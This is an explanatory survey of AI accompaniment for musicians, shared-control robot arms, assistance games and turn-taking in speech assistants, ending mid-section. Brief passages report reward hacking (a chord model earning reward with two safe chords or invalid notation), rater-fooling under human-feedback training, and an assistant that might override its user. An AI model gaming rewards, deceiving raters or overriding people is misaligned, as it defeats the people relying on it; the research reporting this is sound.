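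The program kept closer time than the human on all three pieces, but participants often said their partner was slowing them down. Armstrong and colleagues think equipment delays were largely to blame. Some notes in the Mozart variation sounded as much as 113 milliseconds late. The average asynchrony can stay low despite such delays if the player slows down to wait.

The test has some weaknesses. The human partner was one of the experimenters, and only the human played wrong notes, which gave some participants a clue. The test also measured whether people could identify the machine, not whether they felt in control. A player could mistake a program for a person and still find it hard to lead.

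Studies that cover players' sense of control tend to involve improvisation. In *ReaLJam* (2025), six experienced musicians rated how much control or agency they felt while jamming with an AI system. In *MazzikaAI* (2026), two expert musicians found that an Arabic-music accompaniment kept its own tempo and didn't adjust to their timing. The program couldn't track their beat, so it led the tempo by default.

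### Having influence and feeling it

Laboratory experiments can separate how much influence people have from how much they feel they have. In one, 16 people tapped along with a virtual partner that corrected none, a quarter or all of each timing difference between them. After some trials, they rated how much their tapping had influenced the overall tempo.

Players had the most influence over the partner that corrected everything, because it moved each note by the full amount of the last timing gap. But they rated their influence over this partner significantly lower. Their ratings of difficulty didn't differ, so this wasn't simply because the task felt harder. The player and partner probably overcorrect together, which makes the partner seem erratic even though it is responding exactly to the player's taps.

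With the partner that corrected everything, people kept steadier time when their taps made a distinct drum sound than when their taps were silent. Using the same drum sound as the partner gave no such benefit, and it lowered their sense of being at one with this partner. This may be relevant to the ACCompanion, which can play its part on the same piano as the player, whereas a violinist can hear which notes are the orchestra's.

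*Lateralised neural mechanisms facilitate auditory self-other distinction and coordination in human dyads*, a larger study with a tapping-like task, supports the same conclusion. In it, 25 pairs of people used finger pressure to vary two continuous sounds together. They synchronised better when their sounds were distinct and when they had designated leader roles. It might therefore help to tell the player whether they or the accompanist should lead a passage.

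People can also feel more in control without having any influence. In *You, me, and us*, Fairhurst, Tajadura-Jiménez and colleagues (2023) asked participants to walk in time with a metronome while hearing the footsteps of eight virtual companions. The footsteps were recordings, so participants could not influence them. When the footsteps matched the metronome, participants felt stronger and more dominant, and were more inclined to feel that their own bodies had produced the sounds. Feeling that a sound is one's own is different from feeling that one is setting the tempo, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that designers shouldn't use a player's sense of control to measure how much control the player has.

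*Interpersonal synchrony affects performers' sense of agency* reports that leaders felt more agency over their partner's movements, while followers felt more strongly that their partner had agency over theirs. But many musicians don't want to be the sole leader. In the research Zhang and colleagues review, joint agency, the feeling of producing something together, was stronger when both partners adapted than when only one did. It was also stronger with a predictable partner, and stronger in real duets than in plain repeated notes, even when the timing was equally good.

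Most of these tasks are far simpler than a concerto, and none included an accompanist that could play expressively. Still, the results fit the complaints of the ACCompanion's third pianist, who could influence the program but couldn't rely on it. They also give a reason, besides better timing, for an accompanist not to follow the player completely. A partner that filters out the player's slips is easier to predict, so the player may feel more influence over it.

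### A fourth task for the accompanist

The fourth task that Cancino-Chacón and colleagues propose is to model the feedback loop between the player and the accompanist, so that the accompanist can decide when to follow and when to lead. The accompanist has to separate the player's own choices from the player's reactions to the accompaniment.

If the accompanist plays a chord 40 milliseconds late, a violinist who normally makes up half of any gap will lengthen the next beat by 20 milliseconds. If the beat is longer by only that much, the accompanist's own lateness explains the whole change, and the accompanist should return to the earlier tempo. If the beat is 50 milliseconds longer, the accompanist's lateness doesn't explain about 30 of them. The violinist may be starting to slow down deliberately, so the accompanist should be readier to follow.

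This only works if the program has an accurate estimate of how strongly the violinist reacts, which it would have to learn from the same performance. It could learn faster by occasionally shifting a note on purpose and measuring the response, but that would disturb the music, so rehearsal would be a better place for it than a concert.

Even a perfect estimate of who caused a change wouldn't determine who should lead. A child who rushes during a lesson really is choosing a faster tempo, but a teacher would still hold the beat. To do the same, the program would have to detect that it is being used in a lesson, which no analysis of timing can fully establish. Yamaha's weight γ can encode the decision about who leads once somebody has made it.

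Besides a camera or body sensors for the program, Cancino-Chacón and colleagues propose showing the player the state of the tempo model, on a screen or through touch. A pianist who could tell that the program had registered a new tempo might not need to keep testing it. The researchers haven't yet built or evaluated this.

Another option is to let the player set the balance. One of the pianists in *Dialogue in Resonance* asked for a way to choose how the second piano responded, and Beauregard's flute system from the 1980s had knobs for a similar purpose. Knobs are awkward during a performance, when both hands are busy, but a player could mark passages in the score beforehand where the accompanist should hold its tempo.

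## What changes when there is no score?

Nearly all the accompanists described so far, whether they follow or lead, have the player's notes in advance. If the violinist improvises instead of playing the concerto, the program has to guess what the violinist will play as well as when. It also has to compose its own part, unless somebody has written one beforehand.

### A known accompaniment under an unknown melody

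In a halfway case, a band agrees on the accompaniment to a song but leaves the melody to the soloist. An ordinary score follower would lose its place because it has no written solo part to match the player's notes against. Jiang, Maezawa and Xia (2025) built a follower for this situation in *Improvised Performance Following in Real Time for Automatic Accompaniment*.

When the player begins a note, the system estimates roughly where it falls in the piece from the relation between clock time and score time so far. A neural network that takes the accompaniment as input then refines this position, a step called quantisation. The system uses the result to update its playback.

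Suppose the player began a note on beat 8 at 9.50 seconds, the beat period is 0.50 seconds, and the next note comes at 10.08. At that tempo, the new note falls at about beat 9.16. The player may have intended beat 9 and be slowing down to a beat period of 0.58 seconds, or may have intended a note a quarter of a beat later and be speeding up to 0.46. A written solo part would rule one of these out. Without it, the program has to infer which rhythm fits the accompaniment better, so a note that seems late may now reflect a different rhythm as well as a change of timing. Jiang and colleagues report that their method tracked expressive piano playing better than the methods they compared it with.

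In *Improvised Duet Interaction*, Xia and Dannenberg had a pianist embellish a melody while their program accompanied freely, choosing one-bar units from example performances and joining them together. Newer systems are given neither part in advance and generate every note or chord they play.

### Choosing a chord before hearing the note

A chord should sound at the same instant as the melody note it supports, so the program must choose the chord before it receives the note. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, build this constraint into their model. They divide time into steps of a sixteenth note, a quarter of a beat. With xₜ for the melody and yₜ for the chord at step t, the probability of a whole chord sequence is

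P(y | x) = Π P(yₜ | x₁, ..., xₜ₋₁, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)

Each chord depends on the earlier notes and chords, but not on the note it will sound with.

When a concerto accompanist guesses badly, the right chord comes slightly too soon or too late. An improvising accompanist can play a chord on time that still clashes with the melody. The chord will probably last for several melody notes, so it has to suit the later notes as well as the first.

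Suppose the player has played C and E. A C major chord (C, E, G) and an A minor chord (A, C, E) fit these notes equally well. C major will be the better choice if the next note is G, and A minor will be better if it is A. An A minor seventh chord (A, C, E, G) is a safe option because it contains all four notes and will fit either way.

### What playing ahead costs

In *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much quality a model loses when it has to play ahead. They trained models on 145 hours of synthesised music with a separate track for each instrument. Each model received a mix of some of the instruments and generated the sound of another.

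The researchers varied two settings. The first, future visibility, is how far the input extends past the moment the model is generating. At −1 second, the model generates sound for a moment one second after its latest input. At +1 second, it already has the next second of the other instruments, which is impossible in live playing but useful as a comparison. The second setting, chunk length, is how much sound the model generates before it takes in new input.

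A live system needs enough negative visibility to cover all its delays plus a safety margin. It must also generate each chunk in no more time than the chunk takes to play.

A separate neural network measured coherence by scoring how well two recordings fit together in harmony and rhythm. The original tracks scored 61.3, and tracks paired at random scored 47.9. The last column below shows where each result falls between those two scores.

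| Future visibility | Coherence score | Position between random (0%) and original (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 s | 50.3 | 17% |
| −0.2 s | 50.5 | 19% |
| −0.1 s | 50.8 | 21% |
| 0 | 52.3 | 32% |
| +0.1 s | 55.0 | 53% |
| +1 s | 55.6 | 57% |
| Entire input (best offline model) | 60.4 | 94% |

Among the models that generated sound as they went, most of the difference lies within a tenth of a second of zero. That much sound is probably enough to reveal the beat and harmony the model is supposed to follow.

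When the models were then given input from an unrelated piece, the evaluation scores of those with a visibility of −0.2 seconds or less did not change. These models were continuing their own earlier output and making little use of the other instruments. Longer chunks worsened the problem for models that played ahead, because more of each chunk lay beyond the latest input.

In a listening test with 24 people, the model that played one second ahead won fewer comparisons than real tracks taken from the wrong piece, although the difference was not statistically significant. The test used models from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the input always contained all the other instruments.

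Slower models have to generate music further ahead. Karchkhadze and Dubnov (2026), in *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance*, used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it over many steps. Their model fills in the last fraction r of a fixed window of sound. If it generates w steps ahead, only 1 − (w + 1)r of the window contains known sound, so with r at a quarter and w at 1, half the window is unknown. They trained a version that needs fewer refinement steps and runs 5.4 times faster, which allows a shorter look-ahead, but quality still fell as the look-ahead grew.

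### Is the loss inevitable?

In *LiveBand*, Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026) argue that the training method causes most of this loss. The streaming model, which they call StreamMusicGen, learned to predict each frame of sound from the correct earlier frames. In performance it has only its own earlier frames, so one mistake makes the next more likely. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Training frame by frame also penalises the small errors that even expert musicians make when they anticipate each other and then realign.

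At each step, LiveBand receives the other instruments' latest sound and some random noise, but never its own earlier sound. Its internal state keeps its playing continuous. During training, a second network, the discriminator, scores whole accompaniments of about 12 seconds against real ones. LiveBand learns to produce accompaniments that score as well as the real ones, so a slightly mistimed beat matters less if the passage as a whole fits.

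LiveBand scored much higher than StreamMusicGen on the same coherence measure, although the two were tested on different examples. LiveBand scored 65.1 when it played a tenth of a second ahead and 64.3 when it played one second ahead. StreamMusicGen scored 59.7 when it did not play ahead and 54.4 when it played one second ahead. The original tracks scored 65.2.

Nineteen listeners also rated how well each accompaniment fitted the other instruments, on a scale of 1 to 5. The originals averaged 4.1 and LiveBand 3.4. StreamMusicGen averaged 2.2, the same as tracks from the wrong song. In this test, LiveBand was playing a tenth of a second ahead, while StreamMusicGen was not playing ahead at all.

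So the streaming study greatly overstates how much playing slightly ahead worsens the accompaniment. LiveBand's scores may overstate its performance, though. Its beats agreed with the input more closely than the original tracks' beats did, and Pasini and colleagues caution that their training may favour unusually tight agreement. The input was also recorded music, which could not react to the accompaniment. Much of it was evidently predictable a second in advance, so a person who suddenly changes direction would be a harder test.

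### How ReaLchords learns from rewards

ReaLchords, which generates chord names instead of sound, also starts with ordinary training on existing music. Wu and colleagues used 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords from popular songs. After this stage, the model's chords contained the melody note only 37% of the time, compared with 71% in real songs. If the first few chords were wrong, the model tended to continue its own progression regardless of the melody.

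The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The program accompanies a melody from beginning to end, choosing each chord without the coming notes. Two kinds of neural network then score the complete performance:

- One converts the melody and the chords separately into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It mainly improves harmony.
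- The other takes the melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they belong to the same song. It mainly improves the timing of chord changes.

Neither network needed human ratings. The researchers trained both on real pairs of melodies and chords, and on melodies paired with chords from other songs. They also subtracted points for long silences, stopping early, and holding a chord longer than eight beats.

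The program also learns from a teacher, a model that has the entire melody, including the part still to come. The training maximises

average reward − β · KL(student ‖ teacher)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's chord probabilities are from the teacher's, and β sets how much this counts. The student still chooses chords without being given the later notes, but its reward falls when it chooses chords that are improbable according to the teacher, which is given those notes. The student therefore has to learn which earlier notes help predict later ones.

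Training with the teacher alone raised the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord from 37% to 46%. Adding the rewards brought it to 48%, and a version that also rewarded short passages separately reached 54%. The teacher scored 64%. Ten musicians compared pairs of results and preferred both reward-trained versions to the one trained only with the teacher.

The researchers also shifted the melody by six semitones partway through, so that almost any chord the program had planned would be wrong. The model with only ordinary training never recovered, while both versions of ReaLchords soon adapted to the new key.

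Another, unplanned result was that ReaLchords often stayed silent for the first few beats, as human improvisers do with an unfamiliar partner. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the penalty for silence and the low reward for a bad guess. A score follower's threshold similarly balances the risk of reporting a note too early against the delay of waiting for better evidence.

### The drift toward safe chords

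ReaLchords produced better harmony but with less variety. It used a narrower range of chord lengths than real songs or the model it started from, and the researchers noticed a tendency toward "safer" progressions.

A simple calculation suggests that the teacher may contribute. Suppose that the melody has so far contained C and E, that G and A are equally likely to come next, and that the teacher gives these probabilities:

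| Chord | Teacher, if G comes next | Teacher, if A comes next | Teacher's average | Student's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C major | 78% | 2% | 40% | 28% |
| A minor | 2% | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| A minor seventh | 20% | 20% | 20% | 44% |

The student minimises the average KL penalty by making its probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's. This mean is √(0.78 × 0.02) = 0.125 for C major and 0.2 for A minor seventh. The safe chord, A minor seventh, becomes the student's most probable chord, although it is never the teacher's, because the penalty is severe for any chord that is very improbable under one of the possible futures.

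The reward could also push the program toward repeating a few simple chords, because they fit almost any melody and keep its coherence reward high. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes this drift as reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Reward hacking also happens in language models.

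Their remedy is a second reward. As in LiveBand, a discriminator learns to tell the program's output from real music. Its only input is the chords, from which it estimates the probability D that they come from a real song, and the program receives a reward of −log(1 − D). The program now gets less reward for a dull progression, even one that fits the melody well, and it still loses the coherence reward if it plays a varied progression that doesn't fit.

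If the discriminator improves too quickly, almost everything the program plays gets a reward near zero, so the rewards don't indicate which changes help. After a short warm-up, the researchers therefore updated the discriminator only when the program's recent average reward from it was above 1. For a single sequence, a reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 63%.

They tested their method, GAPT, on recorded melodies and with live musicians. In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord. Variety is roughly the effective number of different chord patterns and can be compared only within a column.

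| Model | Harmony, recorded | Variety, recorded | Harmony, live | Variety, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 36.8% | 29.5 | 44.8% | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 48.4% | 21.0 | 46.2% | 9.8 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 | not tested | not tested |
| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 | 46.7% | 11.8 |
| Original songs | 72.7% | 27.9 | | |

On recorded melodies, the discriminator restored most of the lost variety without any loss of harmony.

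In the live sessions, 12 experienced musicians played with three of the models without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while attending to the upcoming chords. They then rated, on five-point scales, how well the harmony matched, how quickly the model adapted, and how much control they felt they had. GAPT had the highest average on all three scales. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control, but not for harmony. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

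All three models used the same look-ahead of four beats, or three seconds at the tempo of the sessions. Since the delay was the same, GAPT seemed quicker because of the chords it chose. A player who changes key and then hears one of the same two chords has little sign that the program has detected the change.

The ratings don't show how much of this was due to the discriminator, because GAPT also had more varied training data than ReaLchords and an extra term that encouraged variety. The version that lacked only the discriminator would have settled the question, but the musicians didn't play with it.

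The new reward can also be too strong. Doubling its weight reduced harmony on recorded melodies to 45.6% and did not improve variety. When the researchers removed the rule-based penalties instead, the program learned another shortcut, earning its reward with sequences that weren't valid chord notation.

### How fast are current live systems?

Google's Magenta team released Magenta RealTime 2 in June 2026 (Magenta, 2026). It generates continuous music on a laptop, and the user steers it with text, a sample of audio, or MIDI notes. A change in these controls takes about 200 milliseconds to affect the sound, compared with about 3 seconds in the first version. The delay is shorter largely because the new version generates sound in frames of 40 milliseconds instead of 2 seconds.

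A delay of 200 milliseconds is acceptable when the user tells the program to change the style of the music, but it is several times what musicians tolerate when playing in time with each other. Magenta lists live audio input for jamming as future work.

LiveBand's figure of 93 milliseconds, by contrast, is how far ahead of the latest input the model generates. The computation takes 44 milliseconds on average, which leaves time to spare. The accompaniment is late only when the player does something the model didn't predict, and then the sound can't reflect it for at least 93 milliseconds.

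A program that runs on a distant computer has to predict further ahead. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamMUSE, which sends the player's melody to a server and receives the next stretch of accompaniment. It works in steps of a sixteenth note, which last 125 milliseconds at 120 beats per minute. Let R be the round-trip time of a request, rounded up to whole steps. The program should send a request at most once every R steps, and each response should cover at least 2R steps so that there is still something to play if the next one is late.

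For a given delay, the program must guess more of the music when the player goes faster. If a round trip takes 190 milliseconds, R is 2 at 120 beats per minute, and each answer must cover at least 4 steps, or one beat. At 180 beats per minute, a step lasts 83 milliseconds, so R is 3 and each answer must cover a beat and a half.

The researchers tested this with recorded melodies at 120 beats per minute. With everything on one machine, requesting music at every step gave the program something to play 99.5% of the time. Over the internet, the same setting worked only 1.2% of the time. Requesting 15 steps of music every four steps raised this to 98.9%, but the program then had to plan nearly two seconds of music at once.

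Longer answers can be riskier because they take longer to generate. With a slower server on a local wireless network, going from 9 steps to 15 cut the success rate from 78% to 28%.

Delays can also give the program a false record of what was played. When an answer is late, StreamMUSE plays spare notes from an earlier one, so the server's history no longer matches what the player heard. The model had only ordinary training on clean examples, and Zheng and colleagues report that a single wrong or mistimed note can set off a chain of errors.

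Ranking these systems by their delays would be a mistake because researchers measure latency on different hardware and without a common procedure, as *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) points out. The tutorial also treats accompanying a live musician as a separate problem from fast generation.

### When the accompaniment fits but doesn't respond

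A composer has already made the two parts of a concerto fit together, so an accompanist that follows the soloist's timing will also play the right harmony. Without a score, an accompaniment can be coherent or responsive without being both. For example, a program that repeats two safe chords is coherent with almost any melody, but the player can hardly influence it.

Measures of harmony can miss this because they don't show which partner adapted. GAPT's harmony was 13 percentage points better than that of the model with only ordinary training on recorded melodies, but only 2 points better with live musicians. The musicians had probably adjusted their melodies to suit the chords they were given.

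Another GAPT experiment supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues trained a second program to improvise melodies over chords, adapting as it played, and paired it with each accompanist. The model with only ordinary training now had the best harmony, at 65.0%, just ahead of GAPT at 64.8%. A partner that adapts enough can hide an accompanist's failure to adapt, much as people can stay in time with a metronome that works against them.

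Swapping the program's input for an unrelated piece, as Wu and colleagues did with their streaming models, is a more informative test here. If the accompaniment fits the player no worse after the swap, the program wasn't using what the player did.

An improviser's intentions may also depend on the accompanist. ReaLchords and GAPT learn from fixed melodies, so during training their chords never affect the rest of the melody. A real player who hears an unexpected chord may build on it and take the melody in a new direction. There may then be no settled plan for the program to infer, because its last chord is helping to form one. Like a soloist's first rehearsals, recordings of such sessions are risky training data because the player has partly adapted to the program.

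## How do robots and software assistants infer intent while a person is still acting?

Someone steering a robot arm toward one of several cups on a table usually has a settled goal, unlike an improviser, but the robot doesn't know which cup it is. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, the person and the robot steer the same arm at the same time. A joystick has fewer directions of movement than an arm, so steering without help is slow and tiring. As in accompaniment, the robot has to act on partial evidence while the person is still providing more.

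### Which cup?

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, split the robot's job into predicting what the user intends and combining that prediction with the user's own command. For the first part, the robot can assume that people move fairly efficiently. If the hand's path so far would be a long detour on the way to some object, that object is probably not the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, put this into Bayes' rule, which multiplies how probable each goal was beforehand by how well it explains the movement:

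P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) · e^(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the current point, minus the minimum cost of reaching it from the start.

Suppose two cups stand 60 centimetres apart, and the robot's hand starts 50 centimetres from each. Both cups are equally likely targets at first, and every 10 centimetres of travel adds a penalty of 1. After the hand has moved 15 centimetres straight toward the left cup, it is still 48 centimetres from the right cup. Reaching the right cup would take 63 centimetres in all, 13 more than the direct route, so the extra penalty is 1.3. This gives the right cup a weight of e^(−1.3), or about 0.27. The left cup has no extra penalty, so its weight is 1. The probabilities are therefore 79% for the left cup and 21% for the right.

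The robot then blends the two commands:

movement = (1 − α) · person's command + α · robot's command

The weight α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. With two goals, one simple measure of confidence is the difference between their probabilities, which gives these weights:

| Distance moved toward the left cup | Probability of the left cup | Robot's weight α |
|---|---|---|
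| 0 cm | 50% | 0 |
| 5 cm | 60% | 0.19 |
| 15 cm | 79% | 0.57 |
| 30 cm | 96% | 0.91 |

This works well if the person wants the left cup. But suppose they want the right one, and spent the first 15 centimetres steering around a bottle. They now use the joystick to command 10 centimetres per second to the right, while the robot commands 6 to the left and 8 forward. With α at 0.57, the hand moves forward at almost 5 centimetres per second and to the right at less than 1.

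The robot's own movement also hides the disagreement. After one second of this, the hand still seems to be heading for the left cup, and that cup's probability has fallen only from 79% to 78%. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid this feedback loop by updating the probabilities from the person's commands alone, ignoring where the robot has taken the hand. One second of steering right would then lower the left cup's probability to about 46% and α to 0.07. An accompanist similarly needs to separate a violinist's intended timing from their reaction to the accompaniment, as when the violinist hurries to rejoin an orchestra that came in early.

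### Timid and aggressive help

*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) measured the effect of a robot's wrong guess about what its user wants. Eight students steered a robot called HERB by moving their own arms, trying to make it grasp the farther of two objects. In some trials the robot helped them toward that object, and in others it headed for whichever object was nearer, which at first was the wrong one.

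Here the robot's confidence depended on the distance d to the object it was heading for, and was zero beyond a set distance D:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

In the timid mode, the robot's share of control, α, rose with its confidence up to a ceiling, so the user never lost control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. This kind of confidence grows as the hand approaches any object, even one the user only wants to pass.

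The tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30 seconds longer when the robot guessed the wrong object than when it guessed the right one, and the aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower than the timid one overall. Most of the aggressive mode's extra time came from wrong guesses, since it was faster for every user on hard tasks when the robot guessed correctly.

Users mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. All eight preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, and timid help was clearly more popular when it was wrong. On easy tasks they disagreed, and some chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After the robot had been wrong, users said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from the robot's movements whether it was right this time.

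### Helping before the goal is clear

At the start of the two-cups example, a blending robot gives no help because it has no reason to prefer either cup. But both cups are ahead of the hand, so the robot could help without knowing which one the person wants. Moving the hand 10 centimetres straight forward would bring it from 50 to about 42 centimetres from each cup.

Javdani and colleagues built a robot that finds such movements. For each possible action a, it adds up the expected remaining cost Q for every goal g, weighted by that goal's probability b(g):

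Q(a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(a)

It then moves in the direction that lowers this total, with a penalty for departing from the person's command. If the hand is exactly between the cups, the two pulls cancel and the robot waits for the person to steer. An improvising accompanist does something similar when it plays a chord that suits either of two likely melody notes.

Ten people with experience in robotics used this system and a blending system to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. The blending system used Dragan and Srinivasa's distance measure, so it gave no help until the hand was near an object. With the new system, people finished significantly faster and used the joysticks significantly less.

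Participants still leaned toward the older blending system. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new system), the average was 2.9. They also rated their willingness to use each system again on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.9 for blending and 4.1 for the new system. Neither difference was statistically significant with so few people. Participants noticed that the new system was quicker, but they felt more in control with blending, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

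The joystick recordings suggest why opinions were divided. Some of the people who liked the new system changed how they worked, letting the robot do most of the moving and nudging it toward the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot when using the new system, even though they finished sooner with it. Each person made only three recorded attempts per system, and one participant said they had begun to like the new system as they learned its behaviour, so a longer study might have had different results. Javdani and colleagues also assumed that people would steer as if nobody were helping them, but those who let the robot do most of the moving did not.

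Blending has another weakness. If a person steers left around a post while the robot steers right, the average goes into the post. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the general point that a weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Accompaniment mostly avoids this problem because an accompanist can schedule a chord between two likely times.

### What newer robots do differently

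The early systems chose from a fixed list of goals. If the person in the example wanted a spoon just beyond the left cup, the robot would still assign the left cup a probability of 96%, because the probabilities of the two cups must add up to 100%. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) therefore proposes setting the robot's weight by a separate estimate of confidence in the most likely goal, so that the robot doesn't assist with a goal just because it is more likely than the others on the list.

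In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the list of goals change. A large language model generates possible next goals from a description of the scene and of the goals the person has already completed or rejected. Once the robot is holding a sponge, for example, "clean the plate" becomes a likely goal. The robot then uses the person's joystick movements to update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, as before. If the movements fit none of the goals, the robot gives full control back to the person.

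Twelve people tried the system on various tabletop tasks. They spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with earlier methods. The language model also writes the code for the movements, and Fu and colleagues found that people still had to correct its finer mistakes. An automatic accompanist can't hand back control when it is unsure, because the violinist can't also play the orchestra's part.

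Another change is that the robot can now attempt the task by itself. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, started with a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their program doesn't infer a goal. The robot carries on alone until the person touches the controls, and the researchers compared three rules for what happens then:

- In takeover, the person's command replaces the robot's completely.
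- In equal blending, each command counts for half.
- In agreement-based blending, the robot's weight depends on the angle θ between the two commands, with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

Under the third rule, the robot's weight is 99.8% if both commands point the same way, 50% if they are at right angles, and 0.2% if they are opposite. In the two-cups example, the weight would have fallen from 57% to about 3% as soon as the person pushed right. The rule treats disagreement as a sign that the robot is wrong, so the robot also gives way to an accidental push.

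Fourteen people tried all three rules in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They didn't know which rule was active.

| Who controls the arm | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Ranked first, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | not ranked |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 0 of 13 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 4 of 13 |
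| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 3 of 13 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 6 of 13 |

On the real arm, people succeeded about twice as often with help from a robot that succeeded one time in twelve by itself, and they steered less than half the time. Zhou and colleagues think blending the person's and robot's commands equally did badly in simulation because one task required people to move against the robot for a long stretch, and equal and opposite commands cancel out.

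Nobody ranked steering alone first on the real arm, so these people were willing to give up some control. The most popular rule there had the robot yield completely whenever the person acted, much as an orchestra yields to the soloist in a concerto. This doesn't settle which rule is best, since the votes were spread out and agreement-based blending narrowly came first in simulation. People with disabilities may also weigh control differently. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some users preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

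Recent papers also address the old complaint that users can't tell what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves toward a tissue when a cup lies in much the same direction. The user can't tell which one the robot is heading for, so they keep steering even if it has guessed correctly. The paper proposes that the robot take a path that clearly leads to only one of them. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tests a more direct approach, in which the robot displays or speaks its guess. The researchers changed only this feedback, not the method of assistance, and users needed to correct the robot less often. This suggests that showing a pianist the state of an accompanist's tempo model could help, though a pianist has less attention to spare for a screen.

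### Assistance games

The robot that Javdani and colleagues built never acts in order to find out what the person wants. To keep the calculation manageable, it chooses each action as if all doubt about the goal would disappear at the next step. An assistance game leaves the doubt in. It is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. With s for the state of the world, a_H and a_R for the two players' actions, and θ for the goal, the assistant tries to maximise the expected total of

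R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

without being given θ. It has to infer the goal from what the person does. It may also be worth asking a question, or holding back until the person has shown more.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate the assistant's answers. An assistant trained on ratings can gain by fooling the rater, but it gains nothing by doing so in an assistance game, because the reward depends on the person's true goal, not on the person's approval.

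Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400, based on the building game Minecraft. The person has a house plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 space. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

If the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is only 30% sure, placing the block loses 0.4 points on average. Leaving aside what it might learn by waiting, the assistant should act when it is more than 50% sure. This threshold is lower than in music because a wrong action loses no more points than a right one gains.

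A standard learning method failed at this game. Early in training nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by overriding the person, stopping them from placing blocks and placing the blocks itself.

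The AssistanceZero method separates guessing from acting. One part of a neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program uses both predictions to simulate the results of different actions, and learns to choose the ones that turn out well.

Training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people. A program that only imitated these recordings built too slowly, and programs that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible built much too fast. The best stand-in combined imitation with planning. Assistants trained with the most efficient builders did worst when paired with the other simulated people, so an assistant apparently needs to learn from partners with human habits.

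With the best simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of each house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated their partners' helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

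They were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole plan, whereas an assistant that only obeyed would have left the other extra blocks in place.

While this assistant is still unsure, it can choose work that depends little on the details, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline. An accompanist has to play the concerto in order. The trial was also simpler than most assistance because each person had a finished plan on the screen and no reason to change it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game, with chat messages as the actions, but they haven't yet done so.

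### Is a pause the end of a turn?

Some speech assistants are full-duplex, meaning they can listen while they talk. If the user says "Book me a table for..." and stops, the assistant has to judge whether the user has finished or is still thinking. It can slow the conversation by waiting too long or cut the user off by answering too soon.

Full-Duplex-Bench is a set of tests for this problem. As *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes it, the first version includes 353 recordings or synthesised clips in which the user merely pauses and 119 in which the user finishes. It counts how often the assistant starts talking, which is a mistake in the first case and correct in the second. Results for two systems, which *D2* (2026) reports, show how differently they can behave:

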